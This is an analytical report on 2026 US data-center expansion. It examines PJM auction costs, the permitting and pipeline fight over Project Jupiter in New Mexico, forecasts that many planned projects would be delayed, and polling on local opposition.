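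PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.5 billion, or 40%, of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest auction in the table to data centers, Utility Dive reports. The monitor estimates that the auction would have cost about $9.9 billion without them, so by that estimate data centers raised the cost by about 66%. Their share was larger when prices first jumped. S&P Global (2026) cites an estimate of $9.33 billion for the auction covering 2025, or about 63% of its cost.

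About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion comes from data centers that had not yet been built but were expected by the 2027 delivery year. If some of these turn out to be phantom load, customers will have paid for capacity no one needed. PJM's staff have suggested that utilities check whether proposals in their areas duplicate others.

Some market participants put more blame on PJM's own rules. PJM counts only the share of a power plant's capacity that it expects to be available when the grid needs it most, and it changed how it calculates that share for 2025. Suppliers offered about 171,300 MW of installed capacity for that year, up from about 154,100 MW, partly because Dominion's territory had rejoined the auction. Yet the capacity that PJM secured, after this adjustment, fell from about 147,500 MW to 135,700 MW. The new calculation therefore probably contributed to the largest price jump,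 though Dominion's return also added demand.

PJM (2025) reports that participants surveyed after the December auction urged it to revisit these calculations and find out why some plants that were required to make offers did not. The missing offers totaled about 1,000 MW of installed capacity. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the reserve shortfall to a surge in data center demand and supply chain problems. According to New Jersey's investigation, investors are also reluctant to build power plants while data center growth is so uncertain and PJM may change its rules again.

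These explanations are compatible. The monitor's 40% figure is an estimate of what would happen if data centers disappeared and everything else stayed the same. Data centers would have raised prices far less if supply had been plentiful, so they aren't necessarily the only cause of that part of the bill.

### On-site gas and its permits

Data centers that bypass the grid usually burn gas on site for power. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that hyperscalers, AI companies and leading developers are turning to on-site power "one by one". But Wood Mackenzie found that Google and Meta were choosing grid power over independent plants. The cloud computing company Oracle was the notable exception.

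An on-site gas plant that runs year-round is likely to need an air permit that is harder to get. It also needs a large, steady supply of fuel, which may require a new pipeline with its own permits and landowners to deal with. Developers also face long waits for turbines or fuel cells.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Doña Ana County, southern New Mexico. STACK Infrastructure is developing it with Oracle, and its power is to come from gas. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who traced the project through state and federal filings, consider it a rare case of opposition slowing a well-funded data center already under way. They think opponents more often defeat speculative projects that exist only as plans.

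The developers applied for air permits in November 2025 for two gas plants, called East and West. For a plant of this kind, the threshold for a major-source permit is 250 tons of a pollutant a year. The developers asked for annual limits of 248.90 tons of nitrogen oxides at East and 249.97 tons at West, which kept each just under the threshold. As a single source they would have been well over it:

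248.90 + 249.97 = 498.87 tons

The New Mexico Environment Department objected in December. It found that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and that the requested limits were too close to the threshold to enforce. Because of the turbine shortage, the application for West listed 34 turbines of two makes, with the final mix depending on what the developers could buy.

By March 2026 the department had received about 7,155 public comments. It ordered a hearing and moved its decision from April to July, which made the developers' plan to start operating in late 2026 unrealistic. On April 27 they withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction. The fuel cells would cut nitrogen oxides to about 37 tons a year, but they required a new air permit and the same pipeline.

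That pipeline was to run 17 miles and carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, according to KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026). Transwestern, an Energy Transfer subsidiary, had agreed to have it in service by August 15, 2026. The federal Bureau of Land Management used emergency procedures to cut its environmental review from about a year to 14 days, according to Construction Owners' *BLM Expedites Green Chile Pipeline Review*.

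But 0.6 miles of the route crossed state trust land. On March 20 the state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission. She refused again in July, according to the New Mexico State Land Office's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request* (2026). Oladimeji (2026) reports in *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center* that state officials objected to the project's water use, its carbon emissions and the small revenue the state would receive.

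The pipeline also needed approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Transwestern had asked for a faster procedure, but on April 13 FERC staff protested because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. Transwestern failed to fix this within the 30 days allowed. On May 15 FERC opened a full review and demanded an analysis of routes that avoided state land. Transwestern replied under oath that no workable alternative existed.

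SemiAnalysis then moved its forecast of first power from 2027 to 2029. Oracle disagreed, telling investors on June 10 that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pipeline's expected date slipped in August to February 2027. If that date holds, gas will arrive well before SemiAnalysis expects power.

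Oracle has since looked less likely to meet its schedule. In October, the state's attorney general argued that FERC's environmental assessment was inadequate because it left out the data center's own emissions (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*). Oracle was considering bringing in gas by truck, according to *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). Construction of the fuel cell plant had not begun by mid-October because the plant still lacked an air permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*).

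Local opposition and the shortage of power made each other worse at Project Jupiter. The campus could avoid waiting for the grid by generating its own power, but this gave opponents an air permit and a pipeline to contest as well as a building. Delays became more expensive as construction went on. A lawyer for the developer Yucca Growth Infrastructure argued that a late hearing on the air permit would cost her client $325 million a month from November, Source NM reports. In early November the developers joined the state in asking to postpone that hearing, while their finished buildings stood without power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing*).

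## The claim that half of the data centers planned for 2026 would be late or cancelled

Project Jupiter is a single campus, so its troubles don't show how common delays are. The claim that half of the US data centers planned for 2026 were late or canceled goes back to a forecast by Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy projects to energy companies and investors. The original forecast was more cautious and covered the whole world.

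### Sightline's forecast

Sightline published the forecast in *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) on February 24, 2026. The report covered 777 data centers of more than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 projects, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. About 5 GW of this was under construction, while the other 11 GW had been announced but showed no visible building work. Wang concluded that 30 to 50% of the capacity planned for 2026 was unlikely to open by the end of the year.

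Construction times alone would support a more pessimistic forecast. Wang said data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so a project that had not broken ground by late February 2026 would normally open between February and August 2027 at the earliest.

11 GW ÷ 16 GW ≈ 69%

If all 11 GW had followed that schedule, 69% of the year's capacity would have been late. Under Wang's forecast, 8 to 11 GW would open on time, and 3 to 6 GW of that would have to come from projects with no visible construction in February. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that those projects could open in 2026 only with "dramatic acceleration."

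The range is therefore a judgment, which Wang based mainly on what happened in 2025. That year 26% of expected capacity was delayed, and developers postponed another 10% of projects with little notice. Latitude Media gives the 26% as a share of 110 projects, not of capacity, so it isn't safe to add the two percentages. Wang told Latitude Media that she expected 2026 to be harder because developers had planned the 2025 projects before the worst shortages of labor and equipment.

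Sightline still forecast rapid growth. If only half of the 16 GW opened, that 8 GW would beat the record of nearly 6 GW set in 2025, and Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track for a new record. She was forecasting delays rather than mass cancellations, and Sightline's database had only nine canceled projects at the time.

### From forecast to headline

Sightline Climate itself was the first to drop the range. Wang's headline, "half of 2026 pipeline may not materialize," used only the upper end, and readers could easily take it to mean cancellation. In a March press release, Sightline gave the range again and specified that it meant "global data center capacity."

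Reporters who covered the forecast on its first day cited different ends of its range. Axios wrote that up to half of the world's projects could face delays. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, put the share at about one-third and added that some of those data centers might never open.

On April 1, Bloomberg (2026) applied Sightline's data to the United States and wrote that "almost half" of the US data centers planned for the year would probably be late or canceled. It named the shortage of transformers, switchgear and batteries as one big reason. The article was mainly about American builders' dependence on imported electrical parts, especially from China. It cited Sightline's figures that up to 12 GW of US data centers was due in 2026 and only a third of that was under construction.

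12 GW ÷ 3 = 4 GW under construction, which leaves 8 GW not started

Two-thirds of the US capacity had not started, so "almost half" must come from somewhere else. Bloomberg's sentence cites no source for it. It most likely comes from the top of Sightline's worldwide range, but Sightline was about to publish a new report and may have shared a newer US estimate.

Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026) kept Bloomberg's wording the next day, but other outlets reported the forecast as fact, most clearly Tom's Hardware in its headline *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*. The article itself still describes the delays as projected. Futurism wrote that the projects not yet under construction "likely will be" canceled, which went well beyond Sightline's forecast.

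TechSpot presented Sightline's worldwide numbers as American ones. It also wrote that only about half of recent projects were meeting their completion targets, although by Sightline's count most of the capacity due in 2025 had opened on time. In late April, KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026) added community pushback to the causes in its headline. Roughly this version was circulating when news of Google's talks with SpaceX broke in May.

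People kept repeating the claim for months after February. In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the February figures as a "recent" outlook from Currence, the name Sightline had adopted in June. By October the claim was also appearing without the year. The headline of KRDO's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) referred to "nearly half of all planned projects."

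Another report of a halving may have added to the confusion. Munis reports that, according to Wood Mackenzie, developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. This slowdown in new plans doesn't mean that half of the existing projects were late.

### SemiAnalysis's rebuttal

In June 2026 Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued that the claim was badly wrong, mainly because of the sample behind it. Sightline follows large projects that developers have announced, and many of those are speculative projects by newcomers. SemiAnalysis thinks most of these projects could never have opened in 2026 and forecasts that they will open in 2028 or later. It considers a project more credible once the developer has secured at least two of three things: land, a power supply and permits.

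One of its examples is Data City, a 5 GW campus. The developer, Energy Abundance, said 300 MW would open in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. Another is Cloudburst's 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas. Only 50 MW of it was due in 2026, but some public estimates count the whole campus as due that year.

Knuhtsen and colleagues blame such mistakes on forecasts that people build from press releases with AI coding tools. They don't show that Sightline made these mistakes, and they say only what its sample "likely" tracks. But Wang's own description supports them on the main point, because a list of projects above 50 MW announced since 2024 leaves out smaller sites and older plans.

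Counts for 2025 also suggest that Sightline's list is incomplete. It included nearly 6 GW of capacity opening worldwide that year, while Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW in the United States alone. BTW Media reports that the investment bank Jefferies put the year's new capacity at 8.9 GW.

SemiAnalysis also argues that Sightline undercounts construction. It estimates from satellite images that the two largest hyperscalers alone are building more than 5 GW themselves. This comparison may be unfair, because Sightline's 5 GW covers only capacity due in 2026, and SemiAnalysis doesn't specify when the hyperscalers' sites will open. Knuhtsen and colleagues also compare the worldwide 5 GW with the US total of 12 GW, although the matching US figure is about 4 GW.

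Other counts still tend to support SemiAnalysis. Arnold's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* reports that the research firm BloombergNEF found more than 23 GW under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025. Data Centre Magazine (2026) gives 25.3 GW for the Americas, with customers already committed to 88.9% of it. Both totals include sites due after 2026. Futurism gives 6.3 GW under construction for 2027, which would bring Sightline's total for 2026 and 2027 to about 11 GW if the figure comes from the same data. Sites due in 2028 or later may explain some of the remaining gap, but probably not all of it.

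SemiAnalysis's last argument against the claim is that its own forecast has been stable. Over six months, its estimate of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build for themselves and by less than 5% for colocation sites, which other companies build and lease out.

A stable forecast can still be wrong. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that they "successfully predicted" that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. They wrote this six months before that date, so their forecast had only matched CoreWeave's own guidance. A better sign of their accuracy is that they warned clients in 2025 about delays at a site in Denton, Texas, that Core Scientific was building for CoreWeave.

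Much of the disagreement is about what counts as late. Sightline compares opening dates with the dates developers announced, while SemiAnalysis compares them with its own forecast, which never had most of the doubtful projects opening in 2026. If a developer announces a data center for 2026 and opens it in 2028, Sightline would call it two years late and SemiAnalysis might call it on time. SemiAnalysis's forecast could therefore stay the same even if half of all announced capacity missed its date.

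### Delays at well-funded sites

SemiAnalysis is less convincing where it implies that serious projects are mostly on schedule. SynMax, a satellite analytics firm, found that nearly 40% of US projects due in 2026 were at risk of running more than three months late, according to Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article from April. SynMax looked for milestones such as cleared land and foundations and checked them against permits, public statements and interviews.

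Some of the sites SynMax flagged have very large customers. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. The campus was due in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year.

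Oracle and OpenAI both denied being behind schedule. The dispute may partly be about what "on schedule" means, since a company can open a campus's first building on time while most of the announced capacity comes later. But construction executives also described shortages of electricians and pipe fitters, which would slow even well-funded projects.

SemiAnalysis itself describes projects that ran late. At a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius, the developer planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that it took ten or eleven, because suppliers delivered late and the cooling and electrical systems took longer to install than the building took to put up. At the end of 2025, the site had about 25 MW running, against a promised 100 MW. SemiAnalysis still considers ten or eleven months very fast for the industry, so the delay was largely due to an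 overly ambitious schedule.

Both firms have a commercial interest in this argument. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* is a paid product that covers more than 5,000 sites, and the rebuttal repeatedly advertises it. When Sightline became Currence, it launched its own paid product for separating real projects from press releases. In the announcement, *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, Zou and Taylor wrote that "roughly half of announced US capacity will never get built." This claim about cancellation is much stronger than Sightline's in February, but it covers all announced projects, whatever their opening date.

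### Why the totals differ

Goldman Sachs doesn't sell either of these databases, although it uses a third company's data. In May 2026 it forecast that about 60% of the US capacity scheduled for the next year would open on time. It forecast about 50% for the next two years, which is a longer period than the claim about 2026 covers.

Its total for 2026 needs some care. Goldman describes 13.6 GW as scheduled for the year, but this almost exactly matches its forecast after allowing for delays:

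2.2 GW opened in the first quarter + 11.5 GW forecast for the rest of the year = 13.7 GW

The 13.6 GW therefore probably already leaves out the capacity that Goldman expects to be late. Applying its 60% rate in reverse gives a rough figure for what developers had planned:

11.5 GW ÷ 0.6 ≈ 19 GW, and 19 GW + 2.2 GW ≈ 21 GW

| Estimate | Area | Data centers covered | Due in 2026 | Share expected to miss its date |
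|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | World | Above 50 MW, announced since 2024 | 16 GW | 30–50% |
| Bloomberg, using Sightline's data | US | Probably the same | Up to 12 GW | "Almost half," including cancellations |
| SynMax, in Delfineo | US | Projects due in 2026 | Not given | Nearly 40%, by more than three months |
| Goldman Sachs | US | Individual sites tracked by the data firm Aterio | About 21 GW before delays | About 40% |

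The 12 GW figure is lower than the 16 GW figure mostly because it covers only the United States. Goldman's US total is larger than Sightline's worldwide total, probably because Aterio's data includes more sites. Analysts also differ over whether to count the full capacity of a campus or only the buildings due that year, and a few gigawatt-scale campuses are enough to change the total.

The shares differ less than the totals. Three sources with different methods put the share of late capacity or projects at around 40%, the middle of Sightline's range. That makes 40% a better summary than half, as long as it refers to everything developers had scheduled and not just the data centers under construction.

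### How much lateness is normal

Many data centers are late in any year. Historically, Goldman Sachs found, only about 72% of those scheduled for the next four quarters opened on time. The other 28% is close to the 26% that Sightline reported for 2025. Compared with this history, Goldman's forecast for the coming year adds about 12 percentage points:

40% expected to be late − 28% late historically = 12 percentage points

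By this estimate, most of the expected delays would have happened in an ordinary year, and shortages and opposition in 2026 added to them.

Cancellations are common too, though they usually come early. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, used construction records from 2003 to 2025 to follow about 1,700 US data center plans. Developers abandoned 33% of them. The rate was 30% for projects worth more than $250 million, and it varied between about 20% and 45% from year to year. In an earlier study the economists cite, the rate for commercial buildings in general was 46%.

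These rates apply to a project's whole time in planning. Brandsaas and colleagues counted a plan as abandoned if four years passed without construction, and found that developers rarely abandon a project once building starts. So even if a third of all plans are abandoned, the canceled share of the openings scheduled for any one year may be smaller.

The same records suggest that Sightline's build times may be too short. Large projects took about 20 months on average from the start of construction to completion, compared with the 12 to 18 months Wang used. At that average, a data center due by the end of 2026 had to start construction by about April 2025. The average comes from only 48 projects, and some AI developers build much faster, but it supports SemiAnalysis's view that much of the 11 GW never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026.

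Cancellations rose sharply in 2025. The financial services company Baird counted 25 that year, according to Utility Dive, while Sightline's database has only nine. Sightline probably missed some, perhaps because they were too small or too old for its list. But 25 cancellations is still far fewer than half of all projects.

### Openings and cancellations in 2026

The forecasts can't be fully checked until the year is over. Goldman put the capacity opened in the first quarter at 2.2 GW. To reach Goldman's forecast, the industry had to open an average of 3.8 GW in each of the remaining quarters, about 74% more than in the first.

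Later reports describe a construction boom with growing problems. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that construction reached a record in the first half of 2026 and that total capacity in the main US markets was 10.9 GW, with only 1.4% of the space vacant. The capacity total includes data centers that opened in earlier years, so it can't show how many of the 2026 projects were on time. Juriga and Ray note that Microsoft opened the first phase of its project in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in June.

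In August, *Reports* (Vincent, 2026) described research from three other groups that showed the same pattern of building still accelerating despite limits on power, workers and community support. But in late September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported that shortages and local opposition were threatening even high-profile projects backed by big technology companies. This weakens SemiAnalysis's argument that the trouble is mostly confined to speculative announcements.

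Counts of canceled and delayed projects also grew. The Yeshiva World's *AI BUILDOUT STUMBLES* (2026) reports, secondhand, that at least 47 major US projects were delayed or canceled during 2026. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter. Data Center Watch's first report gives the same sum, but for the two years to March 2025. Neither 2026 figure can confirm that half of the year's capacity was late, because a project canceled in 2026 may not have been due to open until years later.

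### The part played by local opposition

None of these forecasts estimates what share of the delays local opposition caused. Sightline listed it alongside power constraints and equipment shortages without ranking them. Wang told Latitude Media that community resistance was "now a true material driver of attrition." Her example was a $1 billion project in Michigan, which a local official linked to Meta. The developers withdrew their rezoning request in December 2025 after months of protest. A project that still needed rezoning then had little chance of opening in 2026, even without protests.

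Others, including Goldman Sachs, put more weight on supplies. Brennan Church, who directs engineering and construction at the developer Hut 8, told Utility Dive that electrical equipment was the biggest bottleneck, with some switchgear taking 40 to 60 weeks or more to arrive. He also said that projects usually break down over "power, permitting or labor, and sometimes all three." Since opponents can slow a permit while a developer is waiting for switchgear, it may be impossible to determine how much each cause contributed to a delay.

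Knuhtsen and colleagues think that opposition mostly stops speculative projects. They point out that four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centers, and that Maine had less than 5 MW planned when its legislature passed a statewide freeze. The figure for Maine is hard to reconcile with the project in Jay, which was large enough to need an exemption from the freeze. SemiAnalysis may have left that project out because it was at an early stage, in which case its method could also understate the effect of opposition.

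Timing is a stronger reason to think that opposition caused only a small part of the delays in 2026. Large projects in the records that Brandsaas and colleagues used spent an average of 15 months in planning and 20 in construction.

15 months + 20 months = 35 months

A typical large data center due in December 2026 would therefore have entered planning around January 2024 and started construction in spring 2025. Most of the surge in blocked and delayed projects that Data Center Watch recorded came after that, too late to block zoning for a 2026 project. Opponents could still contest air permits and pipelines, as they did at Project Jupiter. If the protests of 2026 reduce the supply of data centers, the effect should be largest in 2028 and 2029.

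## The poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed a local data center

The second figure in the May 2026 coverage came from a Gallup survey, which found that about seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their community. People often credit the figure to the Washington Post, which reported it.

The Post also ran its own poll with the Schar School of Policy and Government at George Mason University, but it covered only Virginia and asked a different question. In late March 2026, 35% of registered voters there said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, down from 69% in 2023, according to Halper, Clement and colleagues' *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*. Among Democrats the share fell by 44 points, to 28%. The other 65% of voters shouldn't be counted as opponents, because someone who is uncomfortable with a data center won't necessarily oppose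 it.

### Gallup's survey

Gallup surveyed 1,000 randomly selected adults, Bonifield (2026) reported in The Verge. The survey ran from March 2 to 18, 2026, and Gallup published the results on May 13. It asked whether people would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". According to Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% were opposed (48% strongly and 23% somewhat), 20% were somewhat in favor and 7% were strongly in favor.

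Any sample can differ from the whole population by chance. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the usual 95% margin of error on a result of 71% is:

1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

Pollsters also weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population, which makes the margin of error somewhat larger. The Post, for example, gave a margin of 3.4 points for its 1,101 Virginia voters, about 15% more than the simple formula produces. The same adjustment would raise Gallup's margin to about 3.2 points, so the true share opposed was probably between 68% and 74%.

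Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed a local data center, but Democrats were the most likely to be strongly opposed, at 56%, compared with 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans. Women were also more likely than men to be strongly opposed, by 55% to 43%. Gallup found no meaningful differences in total opposition by age, race, education or income, or between cities and rural areas.

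Opposition was 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West. These regional figures are less precise than the national one. If each region had about 250 respondents, each figure would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points. The gap between the Midwest and the West is probably real, but the gap between the South and the East could be due to chance.

In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Gallup used parallel wording for the two questions, so the comparison is fair. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

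Gallup asked people for their reasons in a separate web survey in April and let them answer in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Semafor reports that 22% mentioned quality of life. About one in five mentioned economic harm, such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining opponents were worried about AI itself. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue.

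### How the wording changes the result

Gallup's question offered no neutral answer. Only about 2% of people gave no opinion, so the 71% who were opposed probably include many who leaned against a data center without feeling strongly about it.

A survey from about the same time shows how much this matters. In February and March 2026, 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Annenberg, which is part of the University of Pennsylvania, lets people answer that they neither support nor oppose data centers. Leaving those people out almost eliminates the difference from Gallup:

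Annenberg: 49 ÷ (49 + 21) = 70% opposed

Gallup: 71 ÷ (71 + 27) ≈ 72% opposed

In March, about seven in ten people who took a side opposed a local data center, but perhaps only half of all adults would have opposed one if they could have stayed neutral.

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute used nearly the same wording as Gallup but added a "no opinion" answer. Its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults and found 65% opposed and fewer than one in five in favor. Opposition was 6 points lower than in Gallup's poll, but the extra answer may have lowered it by more than that, because other polls had found opposition rising by the time the institute published its results in June.

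Two polls in August were much further apart. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,007 adults from August 8 to 12 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants the country to build more data centers. The poll found 46% opposed and 26% in favor, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). Embold Research surveyed 2,045 registered voters from August 8 to 13 for the energy news site Heatmap and found 75% opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

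The polls were taken in the same week, so the 29-point gap must come from their questions and samples. In Public First's poll, 28% of people neither supported nor opposed a data center. Heatmap surveyed only registered voters and asked about a data center near where they live, which may sound closer than "in your community".

Opposition to data centers is higher the closer they are to voters' homes. In April, Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) put opposition at 53% for data centers nationwide, 65% for those in the voter's local area and 73% to 74% for those on property near the voter's home.

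A Decision Desk poll, described in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), found 69% opposed and 45% strongly opposed, close to Gallup's result. The last column of the table leaves out people who did not take a side.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Opposed | In favor | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | 71% | 27% | 72% |
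| Annenberg | February–March | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| National Security Institute | June | 65% | Under 20% | Over 76% |
| Annenberg | June–July | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Public First and ITIF | August | 46% | 26% | 64% |
| Heatmap | August | 75% | Not given | Not given |
| Decision Desk | Not given | 69% | Not given | Not given |

Public First's result is still the lowest after this adjustment. But its poll hardly helps the industry, because data centers were the least popular of the ten kinds of development it covered. Support exceeded opposition by 43 points for new housing, 21 for a warehouse and 2 for a power plant or other electric infrastructure, while opposition exceeded support by 20 points for a data center. Even if nearby land had no other viable use, 49% of respondents would rather leave it empty, and 33% would accept a data center.

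### The rise since August 2025

Gallup first asked about data centers in March, so its poll can't show a trend. Heatmap has asked an identically worded question four times. It found 42% opposed to a local data center in August 2025, 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and 75% in August. Over that year, the share who would strongly support one fell from 13% to 4%.

The biggest change, about 19 points, came between February and May. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* gives the May figure as 71%, the same as Gallup's, so the two polls are easy to confuse. The rise from May to August was 4 or 5 points, not much more than sampling error could produce.

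Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'* (2026) quotes the pollster Adam Carlson as saying he didn't think he had ever seen opinion on an issue shift so quickly. Other pollsters who repeated their questions also found large increases. Annenberg's figure rose by 12 points between its spring and summer surveys. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July. Change Research found that opposition to local construction rose from 26% in March 2025 to 65% in April 2026. This result is not fully independent of Heatmap's trend, because Embold Research is an arm of Change Research.

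Opposition was still growing in the autumn. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found in October that 50% of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home. *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026), an article on Electoral-vote.com, gives the earlier figures as 28% in January and 41% in July. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found in mid-November that 57% of likely voters opposed a data center in their community, up from 52% in July, while 35% supported one.

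Both autumn results are below 70%, but each is higher than the same pollster's earlier figure. The gap between Heatmap's 75% and Rasmussen's 57% doesn't show that opposition fell after August, because the figures come from different pollsters.

### Power bills, quality of life and AI

Developers' offers to cover power costs should work well if people are mainly worried about their bills, and less well if they don't want to live near a data center.

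A survey designed by the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere supports the second explanation. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a large facility in their area would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life, and whether they would support a data center there. Harvard's Salata Institute describes the results in *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

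Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor in whether people supported a data center. Electricity prices also mattered. People who expected a data center to lower prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. But people who expect higher prices often expect other harms too, and when Ansolabehere accounted for those other expectations, the gap shrank by about half, to roughly 18 points.

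"Quality of life" is a broad reason that could include noise, traffic, pollution and even the cost of living. It may also partly restate the opinion it is supposed to explain, since someone who already dislikes data centers is likely to say that one would make local life worse. A survey taken at a single time can't show whether this concern led to the opposition or resulted from it.

The survey also came before most of the rise in opposition. On Ansolabehere's scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, a little below car factories (0.57) and well above petrochemical plants (0.37). Public First's poll the following August suggests that data centers had since lost much of that standing.

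Worry about bills grew over the same months. In August 2025, 28% of voters blamed new data centers "a lot" for rising electricity prices. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026) shows that by May 2026 more than half did, and that data centers had become the most blamed of about a dozen causes. Some of that blame is misplaced, since average prices rose 21% nationally in the two years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But data centers have since raised costs in places such as the PJM region.

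People also seem to be sensitive to small increases in their energy bills. E&E News describes a poll in which support for a local data center halved if it would add $10 a month.

*Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares answers to the same Pew Research Center questions in January 2026 and in July and August 2026. The share of Americans who called data centers mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%. The share who called them mostly bad also rose for the environment, from 39% to 54%, and for the quality of life of people nearby, from 30% to 49%, the largest increase of the three.

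Gallup's March survey also suggests that energy costs explain only part of the opposition. Of people worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% opposed a local data center, but so did 65% of those who weren't worried. The gap was much wider for the environment, with 78% of those worried about it opposed and 52% of those who weren't. Together, these surveys suggest that an offer to cover power costs is unlikely to win over most opponents, though it might win over some.

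Another possibility is that people are objecting to AI rather than to data centers themselves. In Public First's poll, Americans favored building more data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage by 42% to 24%. For data centers that train AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% opposed. The University of Virginia researchers compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills in a randomized experiment. They concluded that people judged the other three on their own merits but used the question about data centers to judge the AI industry, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026).

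Some good evidence suggests that views of AI explain little of the opposition to local data centers. Change Research told some voters that data centers power AI and told others only that they store and process data, and the two groups opposed local data centers at almost the same rate. Annenberg found that views of AI's effect on the country did not change between spring and summer, while opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points. Heavy users of AI were more optimistic about the technology, yet 60% of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of people who never used AI.

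Dislike of AI therefore doesn't easily explain why opposition grew so fast, though it may help explain why data centers are less popular than warehouses. Data centers in orbit would spare people the noise and the local demand for power and water, but someone who objects to AI itself would have little reason to prefer them.

### From an imagined project to a real one

Most people who answer these polls are imagining what a nearby data center would be like. Fortune reports that only 8% of Americans say they know there is one near their home, and another 15% think there might be. Yet Pew found that about 38% live within five miles of one, so many people seem not to have noticed the data centers near them.

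CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that people tended not to favor a local data center however much they felt they knew about data centers. It also reports that most Americans feel they don't know a lot about them, and that this adds to their unease. In January, 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers thought them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026). This doesn't prove that information turns people against data centers, because people who are already worried may pay more attention to the subject.

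Virginians have more experience with data centers than most Americans, but they give the industry little credit. Loudoun County has lowered property taxes by 30% over the past decade with the help of data center revenue, yet 51% of its voters in the Post's poll thought data centers were making their tax bills worse.

Researchers have also tested whether facts about data centers change people's minds. The Rainey Center, a right-leaning policy group, found that net support rose by 31 points when it told voters that modern data centers recycle water. This was an immediate reaction to one favorable fact, which opponents could answer at a real hearing. In a December 2025 survey of registered voters, Clark and Halsey (*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, 2026) compared a data center's water and power use with that of golf courses or an aluminum smelter. The comparisons made little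 difference, and more than 60% were opposed regardless.

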